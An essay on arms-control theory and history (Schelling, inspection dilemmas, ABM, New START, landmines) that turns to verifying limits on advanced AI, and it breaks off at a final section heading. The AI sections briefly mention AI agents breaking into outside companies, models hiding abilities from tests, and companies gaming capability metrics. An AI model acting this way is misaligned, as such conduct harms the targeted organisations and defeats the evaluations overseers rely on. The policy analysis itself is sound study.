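Suppose two neighbors each have 200 missiles that could destroy the other's air force on the ground. Both keep aircraft on constant alert, and leaders would have about ten minutes to respond to a warning. If both scrap the missiles, each loses an option it may never have meant to use, saves the cost of the alert and gains hours to decide in a crisis. But the bargain is a bad one for a state whose neighbor hides 50 missiles, or for one that also needed its missiles against a third country. Before signing, officials can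 ask four questions:

- Would we have used the option we are giving up?
- Would the rival have used the option it is giving up?
- Could we detect cheating in time to respond?
- Would the limit leave us weaker against anyone outside the agreement?

### How binding oneself can help

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1956) explained why giving up a choice can make a negotiator stronger. He imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him. A seller who knows this, and who would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale, has to accept that price.

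The tactic fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet or persuades the third person to cancel it. It also fails if the seller has already made a similar bet at $19,000, because then there is no sale. Governments bind themselves in a similar way when they negotiate under a law that their legislature will not have time to change. Schelling thought that defense treaties between strong and weak nations also worked this way, because the strong state surrenders "an embarrassing freedom of choice". Otherwise, an enemy might attack the weak ally in the hope that the strong state would stay out of the war.

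Arms control depends on a promise to the rival. Schelling compared the ability to make a binding promise to a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. That right is useful, though it sounds like a burden, because few people would lend money to a company that no court could hold to its debts. Likewise, a state that can bind itself can make bargains that a rival would refuse if it didn't believe the state's promises.

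No court can force a great power to keep its promises, so Schelling suggested dividing large bargains into small ones. If two people each agree to give $1 million to the Red Cross provided the other does too, whoever pays first risks giving the whole sum without the other paying anything. If they take turns making small payments, neither risks more than one payment, and both can see that cheating would end a valuable arrangement.

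### The case that arms control serves security

Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, argued that a country could improve its own military position by cooperating with its enemies, whereas most people in the 1950s had treated disarmament and military policy as opposites. He and fellow American strategist Morton Halperin developed the idea in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. They gave arms control three aims, which Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009): to avoid a war that neither side wants, to reduce the costs and risks of the arms competition, and to limit the violence if war comes.

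Their main concern was the fear of surprise attack, which can push even a peaceful government to strike first. If both sides could still retaliate after an attack, neither has to hurry. Each side therefore benefits when its rival's forces are safe, and may want to give up weapons that threaten them.

In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis explains why some strategists disagreed. The United States had promised to defend Western Europe, if necessary by using nuclear weapons first. Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued that the United States could not accept so much stability that this threat lost its force. Jervis replied that even a limited war in Europe could get out of control, so the Soviet Union would still have reason to fear one.

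Jervis thought a stronger objection was that reassurance does not stop an ambitious rival, as Britain found in 1939. So the more aggressive the rival, the more often good arms control and good military policy will conflict.

### Why inspections can prevent an agreement

Arms control agreements are rare, even when they would leave both sides better off. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that a state often refuses to let inspectors go wherever they like because they would learn how to attack it. The paper rejects the usual explanation, that states fear secret cheating, because unrestricted inspections could dispel that fear.

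In their model, one state can arm in secret and the other can monitor it. Monitoring is either "closed", relying on spies and satellites, or "open", with the help of the state being watched. A closed agreement holds if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here *λ* is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and *τ* is the chance that the monitor detects work that has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total gain from an agreement, *W* is what the cheater could expect once armed, *V* is what it gets if the agreement collapses, *k* is the cost of the work, and *δ* discounts future payoffs. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit from cheating. Better detection raises only the left side, so every agreement needs a minimum level of monitoring.

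Inspections can also reveal too much, in which case the monitoring state may do better by using the information to attack or win an arms race than by keeping the agreement.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two limits can conflict. Suppose a state gains 30 from secret arming but loses 50 if caught. To deter it, inspectors need at least a 60 percent chance of catching it. The agreement is worth 20 to the inspecting state, and the value of an attack rises in proportion to what its inspectors see, from zero to 40 when they see everything. The inspecting state would rather attack once its inspectors see enough to have more than a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat, so no level of inspection meets both limits. If the inspectors used a device that revealed less about targets, so that an attack was worth at most 25, any detection rate from 60 to 80 percent would work.

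The model predicts a closed agreement where spies and satellites can detect cheating well enough, an open agreement where inspections are necessary but reveal few other secrets, and no agreement where inspections are necessary but reveal too many. If inspections were harmless, an agreement would be possible however tempting it was to cheat, since inspectors could always look harder. A limit of 100 nuclear weapons should need less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden bombs matter less when everyone already has some.

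### How the model fits the evidence

Coe and Vaynman tested these predictions on three historical arms competitions. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspectors even though it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996. The United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons work also handled Saddam's personal security, so inspectors could not investigate the weapons work without also learning about his security. Saddam and his officials discuss this danger on captured recordings.

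That is good evidence of why Iraq resisted. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that there would have been no war in 2003 without the dilemma. That conclusion is less certain, because Congress had made Saddam's removal official American policy in 1998, and some officials wanted him gone whatever the inspectors found.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were easy to see under construction. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civilian to military production, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. If inspectors had revealed this, France would have seen how little Britain's promise to protect it was worth.

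Cold War talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972 after satellites had made monitoring easier. The INF Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of missiles that were mobile and hard to see from space. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realized it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. Negotiators settled on more limited inspections, including a sensor at one missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

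Political change inside the Soviet Union is another possible explanation for the INF case. Jervis attributes the progress of those years mainly to this change, and the Soviet leadership did not decide that inspections were safe until after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Vaynman's later work gives politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement*, she argues in her 2026 book that uncertainty caused by events such as a change of leaders can make agreements possible.

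Coe and Vaynman estimate that the three competitions account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the dilemma arose in very important cases, but not that it caused 40 percent of all arming. The dilemma gives negotiators a reason to look for limits they can check from outside, or for inspection methods that reveal only whether the other side is complying.

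### Six decisions compared

The governments below gave up or recovered options for different reasons.

| Decision | What the state gave up | What it expected to gain | Who judged it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| US signs the ABM Treaty, 1972 | A nationwide missile defense | The same limit on Soviet defenses, and less pressure to build more missiles | President Nixon, and later many American diplomats |
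| US leaves the treaty, 2002 | The limit on Russian defenses | Defenses against smaller nuclear powers | President George W. Bush and the officials who planned the withdrawal |
| US space policy, 2006 | A chance to negotiate limits on rivals' weapons | An unrestricted right to test and operate in space | The Bush administration |
| US anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Destructive tests with missiles | Less debris, and pressure on others to stop | The Biden administration and most UN members |
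| Five states leave the landmine treaty, from 2025 | A ban that protected civilians, and influence over those tempted to break it | Another way to slow a Russian invasion | Their governments, but not Norway's |
| New START expires, 2026 | A legal cap on Russian forces and the right to inspect them | Room to respond to China as well as Russia | The Trump administration and critics of the treaty |

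### The ABM Treaty and the American withdrawal

The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against long-range missiles. Each could keep two sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Neither could develop defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Each side verified compliance with its own satellites and other national means, and agreed not to interfere with the other side's, so the treaty was a closed deal in Coe and Vaynman's sense.

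The two governments reasoned that if neither could block the other's missiles, neither needed to build more missiles to get past the other's defenses. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, argues that Nixon combined the aims of disarmament, stability and American advantage in the negotiations. The treaty could therefore appeal to people who wanted different things from it.

In December 2001, President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He said the country needed "the freedom and the flexibility to develop effective defenses" against terrorists and rogue states. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* also reprints the formal notice to Russia, which cites the spread of weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles as a threat to America's "supreme interests". The treaty's limits on Russia did nothing to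 restrain North Korea.

Russia's first reaction was mild. President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but not a threat to his country. The White House press secretary welcomed this view in *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001). Ten years later, two officials who had worked on the withdrawal declared it a success in speeches published in *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* (Haislmaier and Holmes, 2013). One of them, Robert Joseph, pointed out that Putin had announced large cuts in nuclear forces on the day Bush announced the withdrawal, while a huge Soviet buildup had followed the signing of the treaty. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), where Joseph was a scholar, likewise argues that American missile defenses did not start arms races and that American restraint did not stop them.

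That verdict came too early to settle the matter. In March 2018 Putin announced a group of new nuclear weapons, including a gliding warhead, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and presented them as Russia's answer to the withdrawal (TASS, *Russia makes rapid headway in making new strategic weapons*). The Carnegie Endowment finds his explanation plausible because Russia first tested the glider in about 2004, two years after the treaty ended. But since the glider was ready for testing so soon, engineers had probably begun designing it while the treaty was still in force.

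American defenses could not have stopped a large Russian attack. But according to the Arms Control Association's *New Russian Weapons Raise Arms Race Fears*, Moscow worried that Washington might one day destroy most Russian missiles in a first strike and intercept the rest. By 2017 the United States had 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, fewer than the 100 the treaty had allowed. Most of them, though, are in Alaska, where the treaty would have banned them, and they are meant to defend the whole country. Leaving the treaty thus gave the United States a real but limited option against North Korea, and gave Russia a reason, or at least an excuse, to build weapons that no American defense can stop.

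### Freedom of action in space

In the national space policy he signed in August 2006, President Bush called freedom of action in space as important to the country as air power and sea power. Under the policy, the United States would "oppose the development of new legal regimes or other restrictions" that sought to limit its access to or use of space. Officials also objected that inspectors would struggle to decide what counted as a weapon under a treaty, because almost any satellite that can maneuver could ram another. A treaty that Russia and China proposed in 2008 would have banned weapons in orbit but not the ground-launched missiles that China had just tested.

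China destroyed one of its own satellites with an anti-satellite missile in January 2007, creating more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. The United States shot down one of its own failing satellites in 2008. Russia destroyed one of its satellites in November 2021, producing over 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and forcing astronauts on the International Space Station to take shelter. Other countries' freedom to test was making space more dangerous for everyone, and the United States had more satellites to lose than any other country.

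In April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would stop destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground, sea or air. She called the tests "dangerous." That December the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same commitment, with Russia and China among those opposed.

The United States gave up very little by making the pledge. It kept its missiles, could still test them against an empty point in space, and remained free to develop jammers, lasers and satellites that approach other satellites. Critics could still fairly object that it got nothing from its main rivals in return. The pledge avoided the verification problem that had troubled officials in 2006, because the destruction of a satellite can be detected without inspectors. Its benefits depend on whether other governments come to see destructive tests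 as too embarrassing to conduct, and a unilateral pledge gives Washington no legal remedy if they don't.

### Landmines on Russia's borders

The 1997 landmine treaty, which Russia never joined, bans anti-personnel mines, which explode when someone steps on them and can kill civilians long after a war. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended that their countries leave the treaty. They said the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland followed, and all five withdrawals had taken effect by the end of February 2026.

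The treaty had not restricted Russia, the rival that most worried these governments, so leaving it did not free Russia to do anything new. They had joined for other reasons, including protecting civilians and showing solidarity with other members, but those reasons counted for less after Russia invaded Ukraine. Mines can slow an attacker and channel it toward defended ground while reinforcements arrive, which matters to small countries with long borders.

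Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and warned that weaker support for the ban would make it easier for fighters elsewhere to use mines again. Norway's choice was less risky, since its land border with Russia is about 200 kilometers and Finland's is over 1,300. The treaty largely benefits civilians in distant wars, who have no say in Finnish or Polish policy, and a government that considers only whether a limit protects its own territory will overlook them.

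### New START and its expiry

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year, and the two regularly exchanged data on their forces. The treaty was to last ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. President Joe Biden agreed to the full five-year extension in 2021. CSBA, an American defense research group, quotes Mitch McConnell, the Republican Senate leader, as complaining that Biden "gave it up for free" instead of using the extension to seek limits on Russia's other nuclear weapons.

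Inspections under New START had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. On February 21, 2023, Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty (Janes, 2023), though his government said it would keep to the numerical limits. In September 2025 he offered to observe those limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments reached no formal agreement before the treaty expired.

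New START expired on February 5, 2026. Russia's foreign ministry had just declared that both parties were "free to choose their next steps". Trump wrote that instead of an extension he wanted experts to negotiate a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". He had long wanted China included, but Beijing refused because its arsenal was much smaller. Less than a week after the expiry, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Moscow would stay within the old limits as long as Washington did.

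Supporters of letting the limits expire made a serious argument that the United States may need a larger force to deter both Russia and China. Negotiators had designed the limits when the United States had one major nuclear rival, and the Pentagon estimates that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. But Russia gained the same freedom, and both it and the United States can load extra warheads onto missiles they already have. If each adds 500, the United States will have more warheads but also more targets to worry about.

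The United States also lost information. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* credits New START and similar treaties with making security more predictable. Satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. Russia's suspension had already deprived American planners of most of that knowledge, so the treaty's expiry removed less than it would have in 2020. Still, planners who have to guess will tend to assume the worst, and the informal restraint that Lavrov described gives neither side a right to check.

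### Keeping room to maneuver inside a treaty

States can reserve some freedom when they draft an agreement. Each method also gives the other parties a reason to rely on it less.

An exit clause lets a party leave a treaty under stated conditions. To leave the ABM Treaty, a party had to decide that "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests, explain them and give six months' notice. Schelling warned that any loophole an opponent can see weakens a commitment, and a rival will be slow to scrap its weapons if the other party can leave in six months. Leaving can be hard in practice, however. Joseph complained that Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush both disliked the ABM Treaty's limits but stayed in it because officials, allies and members of Congress always found reasons to wait.

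The right length of notice depends on how quickly a state could rearm. A missile defense takes years to build, so six months' notice gives rivals plenty of warning. If a state could acquire the banned weapon in three weeks, the notice period would be almost all the protection the others had. The landmine treaty also requires six months' notice, but a withdrawal cannot take effect while the departing state is at war. This rule protects civilians when they need it most, but it also keeps Ukraine from withdrawing during its current war. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead, and other members objected that the text does not allow suspension. A state that expects to need a banned weapon therefore has to leave before the war starts, as several of Russia's other neighbors did.

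Time limits let governments try a restriction without accepting it forever. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union paired the permanent ABM Treaty with a five-year agreement on offensive missiles, which the State Department (1972) described as "limited in scope and time". But a fixed end date also gives each side less reason to cooperate, because cooperation depends partly on what each hopes to gain from the other later. It can also make limits harder to keep. New START allowed only one extension, so by 2026 even two willing governments would have needed a new agreement to keep its limits legally binding.

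An arms control threshold lets a party do as it likes below a set level. It makes verification easier, since a small violation matters less, but states tend to build up to the limit and exploit the counting rules. New START, for example, counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although some could carry many more. Thresholds work poorly when civilian and military equipment look alike. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma this creates for states that want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology. The interwar powers could have made air and land forces easier to monitor by banning all motor vehicles and aircraft, but the cost to their economies would have been absurd.

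Review meetings let parties adjust an agreement without leaving it. The ABM Treaty called for a review every five years and created a commission to settle disputes about compliance. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), the commission kept the two governments talking even when other diplomacy broke down. At the first review, both governments agreed that the treaty was working and needed no changes. But either party could block an amendment, and long talks in the 1990s about where to draw the line between permitted and banned defenses failed to save the treaty.

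Regular meetings can also make governments too reluctant to accuse each other. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington often keeps observing agreements to protect the negotiating process, long after its opponents have stopped. Drafters can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on modest responses to modest violations. A state that finds its rival slightly over a limit might suspend one data exchange or build a matching number of weapons. Schelling made the same point about threats, arguing that an opponent is more likely to believe in a small penalty for each step than in one enormous penalty at the end.

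## Negotiating limits on advanced AI

No treaty limits how capable an AI system may become, and the American government does not want one. An effective limit would have to include both the United States and China, because their companies make most of the leading models. The two governments now talk regularly about AI, but they have agreed only on steps that require neither to give up much.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

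President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, his administration's current name for AI in general, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In Shenzhen in November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but added that "we have to watch it". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had already told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected centralized international control of AI.

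China's leaders express more support for shared rules. President Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's 2023 governance initiative supports talks on a UN institution for AI, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. These proposals would give China and developing countries more say over the rules but would not limit how capable anyone's models could be.

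Direct talks have moved faster. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on AI. Both countries worried about misuse by terrorists and criminal gangs, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms*. In September, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The channel appears in both the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's statement, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. If runaway American agents broke into Chinese hospitals, much as OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered an attack.

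Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November speech that he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing models before release. But according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The two governments have come closest to agreeing on a limit for AI in military decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi went further on November 19, 2026, according to Bessent, who told CNBC they had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in any military decisions AI makes. In the same interview, quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*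 (2026), he described the agreement as covering any "major military operation".

The broader promise would apply to a missile battery that fires at a drone, and the narrower one probably would not. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how it would monitor the other. Until the governments write the promise down, each can read it as permitting whatever its forces already do.

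### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone approving the strike. Most countries want rules for them. In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further talks. The United States supported that resolution but voted against a similar one in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states in the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, backed a call to negotiate an instrument. The 163 figure comes from an International Committee of the Red Cross statement quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

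Those votes are not binding. The detailed talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 members decide by consensus. Nearly 100 countries pushed for a binding treaty at a review conference that ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The members instead gave a group of government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

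According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026), the experts had agreed on elements of possible rules before the conference but had not settled their legal status. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

Supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in 1997. This would avoid the veto, but the treaty would bind mainly the countries that already wanted it. Compliance would also be difficult to check. A software update can turn a remotely piloted drone into one that attacks on its own, so last week's inspection may reveal little about what the drone can do today.

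### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Cold War inspectors could count missiles because each one was large, took a long time to build and had no civilian use. A trained AI model is a computer file, and one with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a pocket-sized drive. Deleting one copy doesn't prove that the model is gone, because another may exist. Inspectors also cannot classify models as civilian or military, because the same model may serve both kinds of customer.

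Compute is easier to count, because frontier training takes huge numbers of specialized chips in data centers that draw as much electricity as a city. But there are millions of AI chips, most of which serve ordinary customers, and a smuggler can hide dozens in a truck. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute.

For example, suppose a forbidden training run takes 10 million chip-days, such as 100,000 chips running for 100 days. A country that hid 10,000 chips would need 1,000 days. If inspectors had a 40 percent chance each year of finding the site while it ran, they would have about a 75 percent chance of catching the project before it finished.

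If better methods halved the compute needed each year, a country that waited two years before starting would need only 250 days, and the chance of catching it would fall to about 30 percent. If deterrence requires at least a 60 percent chance of catching a cheat, as in the earlier example of secret arming, inspections would deter the first project but not the delayed one. A treaty that tolerated the same number of hidden chips every year would therefore slowly stop working, even if nobody broke it at first.

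The problem Coe and Vaynman identified applies here too, because someone who checks a data center's chips may learn how to steal its models or where to bomb it.

### Methods of verification

Governments could combine several methods, each of which detects different kinds of cheating.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power records | Large data centers and their approximate size | Small or disguised sites, and what the chips are doing | Available now |
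| A register of chips, checked against factory and sales records | Chips that an owner cannot account for | Smuggled chips and secret factories | Companies have records, but there is no international register |
| Location checks | Chips that have left their declared site | Chips whose owners have disabled the check | Early versions exist |
| Inspections on site | Undeclared chips, and cables that join many chips into one cluster | Unknown sites, and changes after inspectors leave | Familiar from nuclear treaties, but no AI agreement provides for them |
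| Checks on training records | Training runs above an agreed size | Chips outside the system | Research stage |
| Tests of finished models | Dangerous abilities | Abilities that a model hides or gains from later training | In use, but less reliable as models learn to recognize tests |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false records | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid | Available now, but weakest in closed societies |

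In 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia built software that estimates a chip's location partly from how long its signals take to arrive. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it would be more useful to an owner looking for stolen chips than to an inspector trying to catch a government breaking an agreement.

Checks on training records would come closest to showing what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit described one such system in a 2023 paper, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*

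1. Each chip occasionally saves evidence of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the whole training run, including the data and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and check whether the evidence on them matches the developer's record, repeating small parts of the training where necessary.

Inspectors can check a small sample of chips. If a banned run used 10,000 of a country's million registered chips, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that took part (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). They would have no chance of finding a run that used only unregistered chips, so a complete register matters more than a clever check on the chips in it.

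Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent layers of verification, but that many of the technologies still had to be built or tested against determined cheats. For now, governments could most realistically check a limit on very large training runs at known sites. A limit on how people use existing models would be much harder to check.

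### The ability to stop as an option

A government can work on verification without deciding whether it wants a limit. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, base their strategy on this point in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). They call for an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development on demand. They distinguish it from a halt, the decision to use it. They expect a halt will eventually be necessary and might have to last decades, but they think people who disagree should still want the world to be able to stop.

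The worked example on waiting shows what such an ability could be worth. In that example, holding back at once is worth 10 and waiting is worth 36.4 − 56.4*q*, where *q* is the chance of losing the ability to hold back. If *q* is 0.6, waiting is worth only 2.6, so the government should hold back now. If an off switch reduced *q* to 0.2, waiting would be worth 25.1, about 15 more than holding back now. The switch would therefore be worth about 15 to the government, even though it might never use it.

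Barnett and Scher compare their plan for a halt with three alternatives: an American government project to dominate AI, the current light regulation of companies, and a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low under their own plan, medium under the standoff and high under the other two. These ratings are judgments by people who already favored a halt. They also list serious drawbacks of their plan, including that it is hard to carry out, delays AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy, since a halt has to end somehow.

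An off switch also creates political risks. Whoever could stop every large data center in the world could use that power to punish a rival or a domestic critic. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of locking in bad values or a lasting authoritarian regime as medium even under their own plan. Officials might also let development go faster because they trusted the switch, which would be dangerous if it failed. They could reduce that risk by holding drills in which every major developer had to stop its largest training run for a day.

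### Plan A as a test case

AI Futures' *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a much more ambitious bargain. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors wrote it as a scenario of how their recommended policy, Plan A, could unfold. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. The two countries also deliberately enter a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", which implies that each could destroy the other's data centers.

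These terms would affect the two main parties differently.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| What it gives up | Its lead, its companies' research secrets and a sprint to superintelligence | Secret research and the chance to overtake the United States unnoticed |
| What it exposes | Its data centers to destruction if the deal breaks down | The same |
| What it can still do | Build more capable AI slowly, through several competing companies | The same, with access to the leaders' research |
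| What it risks by leaving | Access to others' research, and perhaps its data centers | The same |

A country that left the agreement would know no more than its rivals, because everyone would have been publishing. Any head start would come from the training it could do before the others reacted. An exit clause could remove most of that advantage. If the others needed two months to resume training at full speed, six months' notice with inspectors still in place would give them plenty of time.

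If the United States left the agreement, it could start keeping secrets again, but it could not recover the ones its companies had published, and its lead would be gone. China would have much less to recover. An American president would therefore be making a commitment in the strict sense, even with a generous exit clause. AI Futures partly answers this by arguing that the winner of a race would not have much of a lead anyway. If that is right, the United States would be giving up less than it seems.

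Publishing all the research would also ease concerns about intrusive inspections, because inspectors could not steal what was already public. But criminals and hostile governments could read the research too, so control over chips would become the main barrier to a dangerous project.

The threat to destroy compute makes hidden chips more valuable. Suppose two countries each have 10 million declared chips, and one secretly keeps another 100,000. The hidden chips normally add only 1 percent to its compute, but if the countries destroy each other's declared data centers, they become the largest stock either has left. A country that feared a breakdown would therefore have a strong reason to hide chips, and a rival that suspected this would have less reason to trust the standoff. This makes finding secret sites even more important for Plan A than for an ordinary limit.

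The AI Futures team recommend Plan A but do not expect governments to adopt it. They argue that most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to write a plausible story of their success, and they invite critics to test Plan A the same way. Writing the story makes the plan's weak points easier to find, but it cannot show how likely the plan is to succeed, because the writers also decided how the other side would behave.

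### Choosing a yardstick

Any limit on AI capability requires a way to measure that capability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed evolving limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Altman admitted that this was "not a natural position for me", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*.

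The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where this limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They also did not specify what role governments would play.

They suggested measuring progress mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. Developers actually divide text into pieces called tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If a model assigns a probability *P* to a passage of *N* tokens, its perplexity is

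*P*^(−1/*N*)

Under this formula, companies cannot directly compare their scores if their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each assign a passage a probability of one in 2²⁰⁰. A model that divides the passage into 100 tokens has a perplexity of 4, while one that divides it into 200 has a perplexity of 2, although both predict the passage equally well. The companies could fix this by measuring per character and using the same unpublished test passages.

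Other weaknesses are harder to fix. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published scores on internal code, so outsiders cannot check them.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies toward more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. This can make the model better at programming or hacking without improving its predictions of text, so a company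 close to the limit would have a reason to use more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's last objection is the most serious, because more of this training could worsen the cheating that Christiano describes. OpenAI proposed using perplexity alongside other evaluations. A treaty could go further and apply a limit as soon as any one of several conditions was met, such as a set amount of total compute used to build the model, a set score on dangerous tasks or a failure of monitoring, so that a company would have to game all of them to avoid the limit.

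### The case for refusing binding limits now

Opponents of binding limits can argue that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors cannot yet check training records reliably, and there is no international register of chips, so any limit signed this year would depend largely on trust. It would also bind the United States and China unequally. A secret American program would probably come to light, because American employees can talk to reporters and American companies can challenge their government in court, but a secret Chinese program might not. The United States could therefore end up complying with a limit that China was violating.

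Limits on AI can also become outdated quickly. In 2023 the Biden administration required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Soon afterward, companies found that they could also make models much more capable by letting them reason for longer when answering. The threshold did not measure this extra computation. Negotiators might take years to agree on a treaty, and amending it could take as long. The dispute over perplexity suggests that even the leading developers do not know what a lasting limit should measure.

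A limit could also prevent defensive uses of AI. Bessent argues that the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, which attackers already use, is for American companies to stay ahead. A treaty couldn't remove the copies attackers already have, and if it stopped the United States from building better models, the people who defend hospitals and power grids might have tools no better than their attackers'. This argument is weaker if the better models leak, because attackers would then have them too.

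The United States would also give up a stronger position than China's. Bessent believes Chinese chipmakers are probably many years behind, and the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips the same week Trump met Xi. On this view, export controls already limit China without limiting the United States, so a mutual limit would leave the United States worse off than it is now.

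### The case for accepting them

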